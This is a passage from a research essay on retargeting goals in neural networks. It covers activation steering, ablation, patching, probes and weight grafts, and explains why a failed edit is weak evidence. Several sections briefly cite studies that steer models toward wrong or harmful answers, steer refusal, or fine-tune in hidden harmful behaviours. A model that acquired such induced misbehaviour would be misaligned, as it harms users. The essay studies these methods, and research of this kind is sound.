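$$T = P(\text{fetches card} \mid \text{door locked}) - P(\text{fetches card} \mid \text{door open})$$

with the edit in place both times. A general attraction to cards would give a value near zero. Perfect use of the card would give 1, but even an unedited agent may fall short of that. The language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which received its goal in the prompt, picked up a key in 100% of runs when a locked door blocked its way and in 17% when there was no door. Its value of T was therefore 0.83. An edited agent that did about as well would be using keys as sensibly as an agent that had received its goal in the ordinary way.

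Abel and Ho suggest a harder test based on combining goals. In their example, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one at one time, and the big piece and a small pink one at another. Combining the two goals should make the rat collect all three pieces, whereas averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. If an engineer had one edit that set the robot's goal to the loading bay and another that set it to the mail room, applying both should send the robot to both places rather than along a compromise between the two routes. Failing this test would be weak evidence against a rewritten goal, because a goal slot might hold only one goal at a time.

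A robot with a new goal could still fail the earlier tests if it isn't good at getting round crates or using key cards. The engineer should therefore give the unedited robot the same obstacles on its way to the dock. If it can't cope with them there, the engineer can't learn anything about the edit from the edited robot's failure on the way to the bay. Passing the tests isn't conclusive either, because going round obstacles could be a habit that helps with any destination, and the edit could still work through a hidden pathway.

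Even an imperfect test of this kind could make a success much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the circumstances exposes 80% of a method's false positives but also rejects 10% of its genuine successes. For the method with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the sensitivity falls to 0.27 and the false-positive rate to 0.01, so the likelihood ratio for a success rises from 6 to 27. The ratio for a failure stays at about 0.74 because the method still misses most goal slots.

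## Can a failure mean only that the edit was too weak?

Yes. An edit can push the robot's network towards the loading bay and still be too small to change where the robot goes. It can also leave other copies of the old goal in place, or change behaviour by less than a short experiment can detect. In each case, the experimenter would record a failure even if the network had a goal slot.

### One strength is a different dose in each network

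Additive steering adds a vector αv to a network's activations, and its effect depends partly on how large those activations already are. Zolfaghari (2026) ran into this problem with five language models in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, and found that probes could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then added the direction that separated them to the copy trained on correct answers, to see whether it would give more wrong answers.

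Zolfaghari's pilot used a vector of the same length in all seven runs, three of which used the same model with different random seeds. Two of the seven runs showed exactly zero effect. The average size of the activations at the edited layer was about 29 in one model and 126 in another, so a vector of fixed length would be over four times as large relative to the activations in the first. When Zolfaghari scaled the vector to each model's activations, all seven runs showed some change.

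The zeros were therefore poor evidence that the direction had no influence, but the later changes are also poor evidence that it controls honesty. Each condition had only 60 answers, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. In one run, the results differed by only one answer between Zolfaghari adding the vector at the highest strength and subtracting it. In six of the seven runs, both adding and subtracting the vector at that strength made wrong answers more common. If the direction controlled honesty, subtracting it should have made wrong answers less common.

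Zolfaghari read only five outputs per condition and did not check fluency across the rest. Many of the edited outputs were one word or short string repeated dozens of times, and a score for wrong answers means little on text like that. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion. The smallest edit in the scaled experiment was already as large as a typical activation, so the experiments may have skipped the strengths between too weak and too strong.

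Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, have a better way to record a miss. They steered models towards refusing requests, using one direction at a time, and defined the dose each direction needs as

$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge T\}$$

Here B(α) is the refusal rate at strength α, and T is a rise of ten percentage points. If a direction never reached the threshold, they recorded that α* was above 20, the largest strength they tried, and not that the direction had no effect. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, 2 of 75 directions missed the threshold. At a deep layer, 46 of 100 did, yet a strong push the opposite way reduced refusals substantially for these directions. (Such a large push could also have damaged the answers.)

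A retargeting failure at one strength can likewise be treated as a lower limit on the strength the edit would need. The failure is evidence against a goal slot only if editing a real slot would probably have worked at a lower strength.

### Copies that the edit leaves alone

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its assistant persona and the characters it plays, using features, which are directions that a second network finds in the model's activations. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature (removing its contribution) rarely changed behaviour known to be tied to it. The paper gives two reasons. Several features may carry the same information, so the others still supply it. The model also picks up the same information at more than one word of the text, so it can recompute what the ablation removed.

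Redundant copies can make rewriting fail, as well as removal. Suppose the robot's network stores its destination in three places, and each adds one unit of pull towards the dock. If an engineer changes one copy to "loading bay", the robot still goes to the dock, because the pull towards it is two units against one. An engineer who tried each copy in turn would record three failures, although rewriting any two together would redirect the robot. Making one rewritten copy more than twice as strong as usual would also work, but it would push the network into an unusual state. The maze network may have had this problem, since editing all 11 cheese channels worked better than editing one, and real cheese worked better still.

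A patch can work even when an ablation fails. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that, when there are redundant copies, patching one of them can flip a decision even if removing any single copy can't. A patch's effect depends on how far the new value is from the old one, while an ablation's effect depends on how much the copy was contributing.

The edit may also cover too few words or last for too few steps. Danilov and colleagues found features that could bring the assistant back after the model had begun playing a character, but only if the edit covered at least part of a later user message. Someone who edited only the model's replies would have missed this effect. Bush and colleagues observed that a Sokoban-playing agent almost always corrects mistakes in its plan at later steps, so it might correct a one-step edit to its goal too.

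### Later layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Three attention heads play a large part in writing the name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

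Backup heads are hard to find beforehand because a dormant one looks irrelevant in the intact network. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads first and measured how much more each remaining head mattered. This method identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network and 0.5 for guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already there before the edit. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied those neurons along a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value and −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

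$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If γ is negative, the component works against the neurons' signal even in the unedited model. When an experimenter weakens the signal, this opposition weakens too, so the verdict changes less than expected. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. The evidence comes mainly from this one task, and other mechanisms may matter elsewhere. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed part of the compensation to the step that rescales a model's activations, but Ahmad and colleagues found that this step mattered very little in their task.

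They also found that moving the most important neurons all the way to their opposite values reduced the models' preference for the original verdict by 53–57%, but didn't reverse it on average. The edit was in the right place and in the right direction, but an experimenter who looked only for changed answers could easily have called it a failed retargeting.

A language model can also recover while it is answering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and made a better second attempt in 3.8% of its responses, with the edit still running. The smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, so this kind of recovery probably explains few failures. Still, if a robot set off for the loading bay and then turned back to its dock, someone who recorded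 only where it ended up would think the edit had simply failed.

### Why more strength isn't always the answer

An edit can also fail because the vector pushes in the wrong direction for some inputs, which increasing α would not fix. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, using one Llama 2 model. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Steering worked better when the examples used to build a vector gave similar directions.

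This confirmed earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024). According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they also found that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering. That makes vectors less likely to generalise well in retargeting, where the network usually doesn't pursue the new goal at all beforehand. It also means an average effect near zero could hide large effects that cancel out.

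The other problem is that a stronger edit can damage the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, tested eleven language models and found that the presence of the target concept mostly rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. The models' general ability to predict text gets worse as the strength moves away from zero in either direction. They also prove that if the experimenter steers every word of the prompt with a large enough vector, the output stops depending on the prompt. A robot in the same condition would act the same way wherever it was, so it couldn't be navigating to anything.

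A stronger edit is less likely to miss a slot by being too weak, but it pushes the activations further from their natural range, where it may activate a hidden pathway or damage the skills that the new goal needs. Danilov and colleagues chose strong edits to make effects easy to see. At those strengths, many random directions also had effects consistent enough to pass their test (72%, 60% and 40% in the early, middle and late layers they studied). None of the random directions brought out the assistant persona, so the controls for specificity described earlier still help.

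### Reading a dose-response curve

The experimenter can try many edit strengths and plot a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect changes with strength. Retargeting needs two curves, one for how often the network pursues the new goal and one for its general competence. For the robot, competence could mean moving without colliding or going in circles.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which steered a Qwen model towards harmful answers on 313 prompts, shows why the second curve matters. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. Only 63 were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. Few answers were both coherent and harmful at strength 1 because the edit was too weak, and at strength 5 because it had made nearly all of them incoherent.

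| Pursuit of the new goal | Competence | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or still rising slowly at the highest strength | Intact throughout | The edit may be too weak, and the experimenter should go higher |
| Rises well above baseline, then falls | Intact during the rise, then fails | The edit has found something it can use to redirect the network |
| Flat at every strength | Intact at first, then fails | There is nothing here that this edit can use |
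| Rises only as competence fails, or rises equally for v and −v | Fails | General disruption |

The third row is the most useful failure for a reductionist, although the goal slot might still be somewhere else or use another code. To establish this kind of failure, the experimenter needs to test closely spaced strengths, because wider gaps could miss a narrow range in which the edit works. Equal effects from v and −v suggest disruption, but unequal effects don't show that the network has a goal slot, as the one-sided cheese vector illustrates.

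Increasing the strength of an edit often helps only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a model towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. The behaviours were generally strongest at low to moderate steering strengths and weakened beyond them, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased. The best strength also varies between directions. McKenzie and colleagues found that a single strength for all their features was too strong for some and too weak for others. An average over many edits at one strength can therefore show little effect even if each edit would work at its own best strength.

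Trying many strengths gives an edit more chances to succeed by luck. The experimenter can guard against this by choosing the strength in one set of buildings and reporting the result from another.

### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose the unedited robot ends up at the loading bay in 5% of episodes by accident, and the edit raises this to 15%. That is far from competent pursuit of a new goal, but it would be a good reason to try a stronger or broader edit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the engineer needs roughly this many episodes with the edit, and as many without it:

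$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.05(0.95)+0.15(0.85)]}{(0.15-0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the test's power. With 60 episodes per condition, as in Zolfaghari's experiment, the power would be only about 45%, so the engineer would miss a real tripling more than half the time.

A result that isn't statistically significant can therefore be compatible with a wide range of effects, which reporting "no effect" would hide. If the robot reached the bay in 3 of 60 episodes without the edit and 7 of 60 with it, the approximate 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 16.

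The calculation also assumes independent episodes. Running the robot many times in the same few buildings adds less information than the same number of independent episodes would. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that an edit can change a model's probabilities without visibly changing the outputs it samples. Recording the probability of each turn might therefore show the engineer that the edit is working before the robot ever reaches the bay.

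Sensitivity depends partly on power. Suppose that if the robot has a goal slot, there is a 60% chance that the edit raises its arrivals to 15%, and otherwise the edit does nothing. With 60 episodes per condition, the power is 0.45, so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. If the false-positive rate is 0.05, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. With 140 episodes, the sensitivity rises to 0.48 and the ratio falls to 0.55. Running thousands of episodes would lower the ratio to about 0.42 but no further, because extra episodes can't reveal a slot that the edit doesn't affect.

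## Can a failure mean that the edit was aimed at the wrong place?

An edit can miss the goal slot, and then a stronger edit or more episodes won't help. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong basis for describing the activations, the wrong layer, or the wrong component, such as the activations when the goal is in the weights. The clearest example comes from a network trained on the board game Othello, where a second team found what the first team had missed with its simplest method.

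### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million randomly played games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but in new games the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model tracked the board internally.

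Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer. Linear probes on an untrained network got 27–29% wrong, so training seemed to have added little. Nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that any record of the board in the network did not have a simple linear form.

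A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing the probes' labels. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

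A little algebra shows why the first labels failed. Suppose the network adds a vector v to its activations when a disc on some square is "mine" and subtracts v when it is "yours". A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, and for a white disc it is the other way round. If both kinds of turn are equally common, the average difference between activations for a black disc and for a white one is

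$$\bar h_{\text{black}} - \bar h_{\text{white}} = \tfrac12\,(v - v) - \tfrac12\,(-v + v) = 0$$

If an experimenter built a steering vector for "black" in the usual way, by subtracting one average activation from the other, the result would be close to zero, and scaling it up would only amplify noise.

The same cancellation explains the linear probes' scores. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on disc colour would be right roughly 76% of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2). Nonlinear probes can do better because they can combine "mine" with whose turn it is.

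Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's record of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square, and they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already edited this record before anyone knew its simple form. They adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, which left an average of 0.12 errors. But a team that had used only linear probes for black and white could easily have concluded that the model had no such record.

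The right labels might have been predicted from the rules of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. A good way to choose a basis is therefore to ask what information the network needs for its task. The delivery robot, for example, has to choose which way to turn, so its network might record that the destination is ahead and to the left, rather than in the north-west corner of the building. A vector for "north-west corner", averaged over many positions and headings, could cancel out just as the vector for "black" does.

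Knowing the task doesn't always tell an experimenter which quantity a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. You could say it represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, and the formula for gravity uses the square. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. An experimenter may try every basis that seems sensible and still miss the one the network uses.

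### Codes that follow a curve

Even with the right labels, a network may not arrange the values of a variable along a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes so many days after another. They averaged the model's activations for each correct answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order. They then moved the activations from one day to another by two routes:

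$$\text{straight line: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curve: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here h₀ and h₁ are the activations for the two days, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along a curve fitted through the averages, and s converts a position on the curve back into activations. As t rises from 0 to 1, both routes go from the first day to the second.

The model's answers passed through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. The researchers also measured how far the answers strayed from the pattern of the model's unedited answers. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the answers strayed about 2.8 times as far on average along the straight line as along the curve. The same kind of problem appeared in a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight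 line, the car in the predicted frame was blurred or in an ambiguous position, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

Both routes end at the same activations, so a straight-line edit of exactly the right size does arrive. It goes wrong if the experimenter stops partway or reuses one vector from a different starting point. Suppose the robot's network stores the direction of its destination as a point on a circle, with "ahead" at (1, 0), "left" at (0, 1) and "behind" at (−1, 0). The vector from "ahead" to "left" is (−1, 1). An engineer might hope that it means "a quarter-turn further left", and that adding it to "left" would give "behind". With strength α, the result is

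$$(0,\,1) + \alpha\,(-1,\,1) = (-\alpha,\; 1+\alpha)$$

The second number is always larger than the size of the first, so the point's direction stays closer to "left" than to "behind" no matter how large α becomes. The engineer would see a failure at every strength on a dose-response curve, even though the network stores the direction in just two numbers.

Wurgaft and colleagues could fit a curve because they had activations for every weekday. If a robot has only ever gone to its dock, there are no activations for wanting to go elsewhere. An engineer could fit a curve for the robot's belief about the dock's direction, but would still have to guess how the network would represent a different goal.

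### Are single neurons a better place to aim?

Researchers have mostly looked for directions spread over many neurons because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they gave up on single neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

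Cammarata partly blames weak tools for the earlier results. If so, they are another case where researchers concluded that something was absent because their method couldn't detect it. But the networks have changed too. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an image network called InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99–100% of them. So the earlier judgment that the layer's neurons made no sense was partly right about the old network.

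The choice of what to examine also matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper), which explains a pattern that otherwise looks incoherent. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

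This makes neurons a sensible basis to try early in a retargeting experiment, but it doesn't make it likely that one neuron holds the goal. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features that researchers train separate networks to extract, but a sparse description can still involve many neurons.

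The number of neurons involved may also grow with the size of the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token in one model and found that its predictions got only slightly worse. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. If goals work like this, an experimenter might be able to read every neuron involved in a goal and still fail to redirect the network by editing a few of them.

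### One layer at a time

The grid-navigation experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* show that information can be readable in a layer even when editing it there doesn't change behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B receives a map as text, reasons about it in writing and then names a move. The researchers trained probes on activations at the markers that frame the model's messages, just before and just after its reasoning. Before the reasoning, a nonlinear probe correctly identified what was in each cell about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The researchers concluded that the model encodes its map nonlinearly.

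That conclusion may repeat the mistake about Othello-GPT. The linear probe received the activations h along with the coordinates (x, y) of the cell in question, so its score for each type of cell c had the form

$$w_c \cdot h + a_c\,x + b_c\,y + d_c$$

For any one map, h is the same for every cell, so the probe can only divide the map into blocks with straight edges and no dents or holes, at most one for each type of cell. These maps have walls around the edge and open floor inside, a layout the probe can't reproduce. The Othello probes didn't have this limitation because they used separate weights for every square. This linear probe would therefore do badly even if GPT-OSS-20B stored its map in the same linear form as Othello-GPT.

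The patching experiments used pairs of maps that differed in the position of the agent or the goal square and called for different moves. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other at four places: the whole text of the map, only the altered cells, the marker before the reasoning and the marker after it. When they patched a single layer (the 7th, 15th or 23rd), the model's move never changed in 456 runs. When they patched all layers, the move did change, but only if they patched the text of the map or the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where both maps called for the same move, the move stayed the same, so patching didn't simply break the model. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

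All 456 runs failed. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.7%, so a small sample can't explain the result. These particular patches almost certainly don't work, but their failure is weak evidence about whether the model relies on an internal map.

Othello-GPT is a useful comparison because researchers can read and rewrite its internal record of the board almost perfectly. Li and colleagues expected that editing one layer would rarely be enough, since later layers also use earlier records of the board that the edit doesn't change. They therefore edited every layer from a chosen starting point onwards. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model changed its predictions only if they edited enough layers. An experimenter who edited only one layer could have seen the edit fail, even though the network certainly has a record of the board and uses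 it.

An edit to GPT-OSS-20B can also fail because the model has already written out its reasoning when it reaches the marker that follows it, and that text may already name the move. Patching one layer at the marker leaves the text unchanged, so the model can still attend to it.

The successful patches don't reveal much about location either. Replacing every layer's activations throughout the text of the map is almost the same as showing the model the other map. Replacing them all at the last token before the answer is nearly certain to work, as it was in the function-vector experiments. To learn where the model uses its map, the researchers could shrink a working patch until the move stops changing, for example by patching only the first half of the layers.

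Even a successful patch to one layer would have changed only a belief about where the agent or the goal square is, not the goal that the prompt sets.

### Activations or weights?

The Craftax experiments are a more direct attempt at retargeting. Craftax is a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. The experimenter trained a network of about five million weights to play the game, then tried to make it pursue other goals by editing first its activations and then its weights.

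The experimenter trained linear probes to identify which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the raw observation, the description of the game given to the agent as input. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations didn't make the agent pursue the corresponding goals. The experimenter concluded that the agent did not appear to represent explicit goals internally.

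The comparison with the raw observation is a good safeguard against a false discovery, because a probe might read "there is a cow nearby" and the experimenter might mistake this for "the agent wants to hunt a cow". But it's a poor way to show that there are no goals. Suppose the agent's current goal G depends only on its observation O, and the network computes its activations H from O. A basic result in information theory then gives

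$$I(G;H) \le I(G;O)$$

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The activations can't contain more information about the goal than the observation does, even if the network works out the goal explicitly and acts on it. A linear probe could still do better on the activations if the network had put the information into a more convenient form, but probes on the observation were already so accurate that there was little room for improvement. (This agent also remembers some past observations, so the limit isn't strict.)

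A goal that never changes is even harder for a probe to find, because probes learn from differences between situations. If the agent always wants to complete as many achievements as possible, there are no examples of it wanting anything else. The network's weights could encode such a goal without any activation representing it. The probes looked for temporary goals, such as finding a particular resource, and that search could fail completely in an agent with a fixed overall goal.

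The failure of the steering vectors is only weak evidence that the agent has no explicit goals, because the probes may have mainly learned features of the observation. In that case, their vectors would mainly have changed the agent's representation of what it observes, and there would be little reason to expect them to redirect the agent. The failure does count against the narrower claim that the network stores one of these candidate goals along a direction that a linear probe can find and additive steering can control.

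The experimenter recognised that goals might be in the weights and tried weight grafts next. The experimenter fine-tuned copies of the agent with different rewards, such as for hunting cows or gathering coal, then copied some of the changed weights into the original agent and measured its average score over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copies' scores.

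### Strengthened reflexes

The experimenter found these results inconclusive but leaned towards a reductionist reading. On this reading, training an agent to gather coal strengthens its existing habits around coal, and the agent doesn't plan how to get more. The grafts also seemed to use weights tied to particular goals, rather than a common set that an experimenter could redirect to any goal.

If the network has a single goal slot, grafts for coal and for cows should change many of the same weights to different values. If they strengthen separate habits, they should change mostly different weights. Two random sets of 50,000 weights out of five million would share about

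$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 500$$

weights, or 1% of each set, so a much larger overlap would need an explanation. It wouldn't have to be a goal slot, since some layers may change a lot in any fine-tuning. A small overlap could also mislead, because training can often produce the same change in behaviour through different weights. The experimenter should therefore also fine-tune two copies for the same goal, using different random seeds. If two grafts for coal overlap no more than a graft for coal and a graft for cows do, the overlap says nothing about goals.

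Behaviour could provide better evidence. Mining coal in Craftax requires a pickaxe. Suppose the grafted agent starts without one, in a place where it can't see any coal. An agent that wants coal should make a pickaxe sooner than the original agent and then go looking for coal. An agent with a stronger coal reflex should mine more coal when it has a pickaxe and comes across some, but it has no special reason to prepare. As in the key card test, the experimenter would need to check that the graft doesn't simply make the agent fond of making pickaxes.

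The reflex reading is plausible partly because the new goals were familiar to the agent. Two rewarded basic actions useful for moving around, and the rest rewarded things the agent had already learned to do once per episode. To score well on those, it only had to do them more often. The agent could therefore have scored well without planning for a new goal, though a high score doesn't rule out such planning.

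### Does a graft find a goal or install one?

A graft copies the results of training, so grafting all five million weights would just reproduce the fine-tuned agent. Its success would not be evidence that the original had a goal slot. A graft is evidence of one only to the extent that it needs few weights. But 50,000 weights could hold a lot of newly learned behaviour, so even a graft that small might install something the original network never had.

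Some findings suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model has already learned. Shone and Dunlap studied language models that they or others had trained to show hidden or harmful behaviours, and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons had acquired in earlier training. Another experimenter trained a small agent alternately to fetch purple keys and blue keys. After some initial learning, the agent could return to a high score on either colour within 15 rounds of training, fewer than it had first needed to learn either one, so something useful for both goals must have survived each switch.

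Reuse makes it less likely that a graft builds a new goal from nothing, but it doesn't favour realism over reductionism, because both realists and reductionists expect the change to be small and fast. A realist can say that training rewrote the contents of a slot and left the engine unchanged, while a reductionist can say that it strengthened some existing habits and weakened others.

A simple control would help show whether the location of the graft matters. The experimenter could choose 50,000 weights at random and train only those for the new goal. If the agent did as well as it did with the original graft, the graft's small size would be little evidence of where the network keeps its goals, because almost any 1% of the weights would do. If the agent did much worse, it would seem more likely that the graft's location matters.

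A harder test would be to write a goal without training for it. Suppose the experimenter compares the grafts for coal, iron and cows, works out how the shared weights encode each target, and calculates the values for diamonds. If those values made the original agent seek diamonds, the experimenter would have found a code that the network can already respond to, since there would have been no training for diamonds. If they didn't, the failure would be hard to interpret for the reasons in this section. For instance, the code might be nonlinear, and three examples might be too few to work it out.

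### What one method can rule out

To redirect a network, the experimenter has to get the basis, the layer and the component right at the same time. The sensitivity of an edit is then a product of probabilities:

$$s = P(\text{right basis}) \times P(\text{right layers}) \times P(\text{right component}) \times P(\text{success if all are right})$$

Each probability here depends on the earlier choices being right. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three are 0.5 and the last is 0.75. The sensitivity is their product, about 0.09. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, a failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so someone who started at 50% confidence in a goal slot would drop only to 49%.

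Settling one of these choices doesn't help much. If the experimenter became certain of the basis, the sensitivity would rise to 0.19 and a failure would lower confidence to 46%. If all three probabilities rose to 0.9 instead, the sensitivity would be 0.55 and a failure would lower confidence to 32%. A good probe result can therefore give false reassurance, because it may settle the basis but leave the layer and the component uncertain.

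A failed edit is most informative about a claim that specifies all three. The evidence counts against the claim that GPT-OSS-20B's choice of move depends on its activations at this marker in layer 15 alone. A failed edit doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B has no internal map or that the Craftax agent has no goals.

Othello-GPT shows that a competent team can miss a simple representation by choosing a natural but wrong set of labels, but it doesn't justify assuming that every failure has this cause. The case is well known because there was a representation to find. If the network had kept no record of the board, linear probes for black and white would have done badly too, and later attempts with other labels would have found nothing and attracted little attention. To know how often the labels are at fault, researchers would need a record of all the second attempts, including the ones that also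 failed.

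## Can either side explain away an unwelcome result?

Either side can explain away an unwelcome result. If an engineer fails to redirect the delivery robot, a goal realist can say that the robot's goal slot uses a code nobody has tried. If the engineer succeeds, a reductionist can say that the edit only changed a belief. Such replies are sometimes right. Othello-GPT did represent the board in an unexpected form, and the edit to the maze network probably did change its record of where the cheese was. But if someone has a reply ready for every possible result, the experiment can't test their claim.

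### A slot that nobody can rewrite

After a failed edit, a realist can say that the slot uses a nonlinear code, that it is spread through the network, or that nobody has found it yet. Believing in a clean slot limits these replies, because a clean slot implies that some edit, small compared with the network, would change the goal without affecting the network's skills.

When linear edits fail, the goal may still be stored in a nonlinear code. Li and colleagues rewrote Othello-GPT's board through nonlinear probes before anyone knew that a linear code existed. This explanation predicts that a nonlinear edit will work where linear ones failed. The goal may also be stored in several copies, which predicts that rewriting all of them together will work.

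If "spread out" means that the same weights hold the goal, the map and the route planner, so that no edit can change the goal without changing the skills, then the network has no separable part to call a slot. Allowing larger edits doesn't solve this problem, because an engineer who may rewrite every weight can turn any network into any other network of the same design. Even a network made entirely of habits would then count as having a slot.

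The reply that nobody has found the right edit yet is harder to judge, because it doesn't predict which edit will work. It could still be true, since a small edit can exist without anyone having found it.

### An earlier argument about beliefs

Philosophers had a very similar argument about beliefs in the 1990s. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) began with the common-sense idea that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Henry can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Inspector Clouseau can believe both that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running. He could work out from either belief that the butler is lying, and there is normally a fact about which one he used.

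They then trained Network A, which had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which it had not seen in training. They trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of Network B represented the extra sentence. Every weight helped to store many sentences, so it made no sense to ask whether a network had used one particular belief. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

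One objection was that the networks might store each sentence separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule out such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought the critic had to show that such a code was likely.

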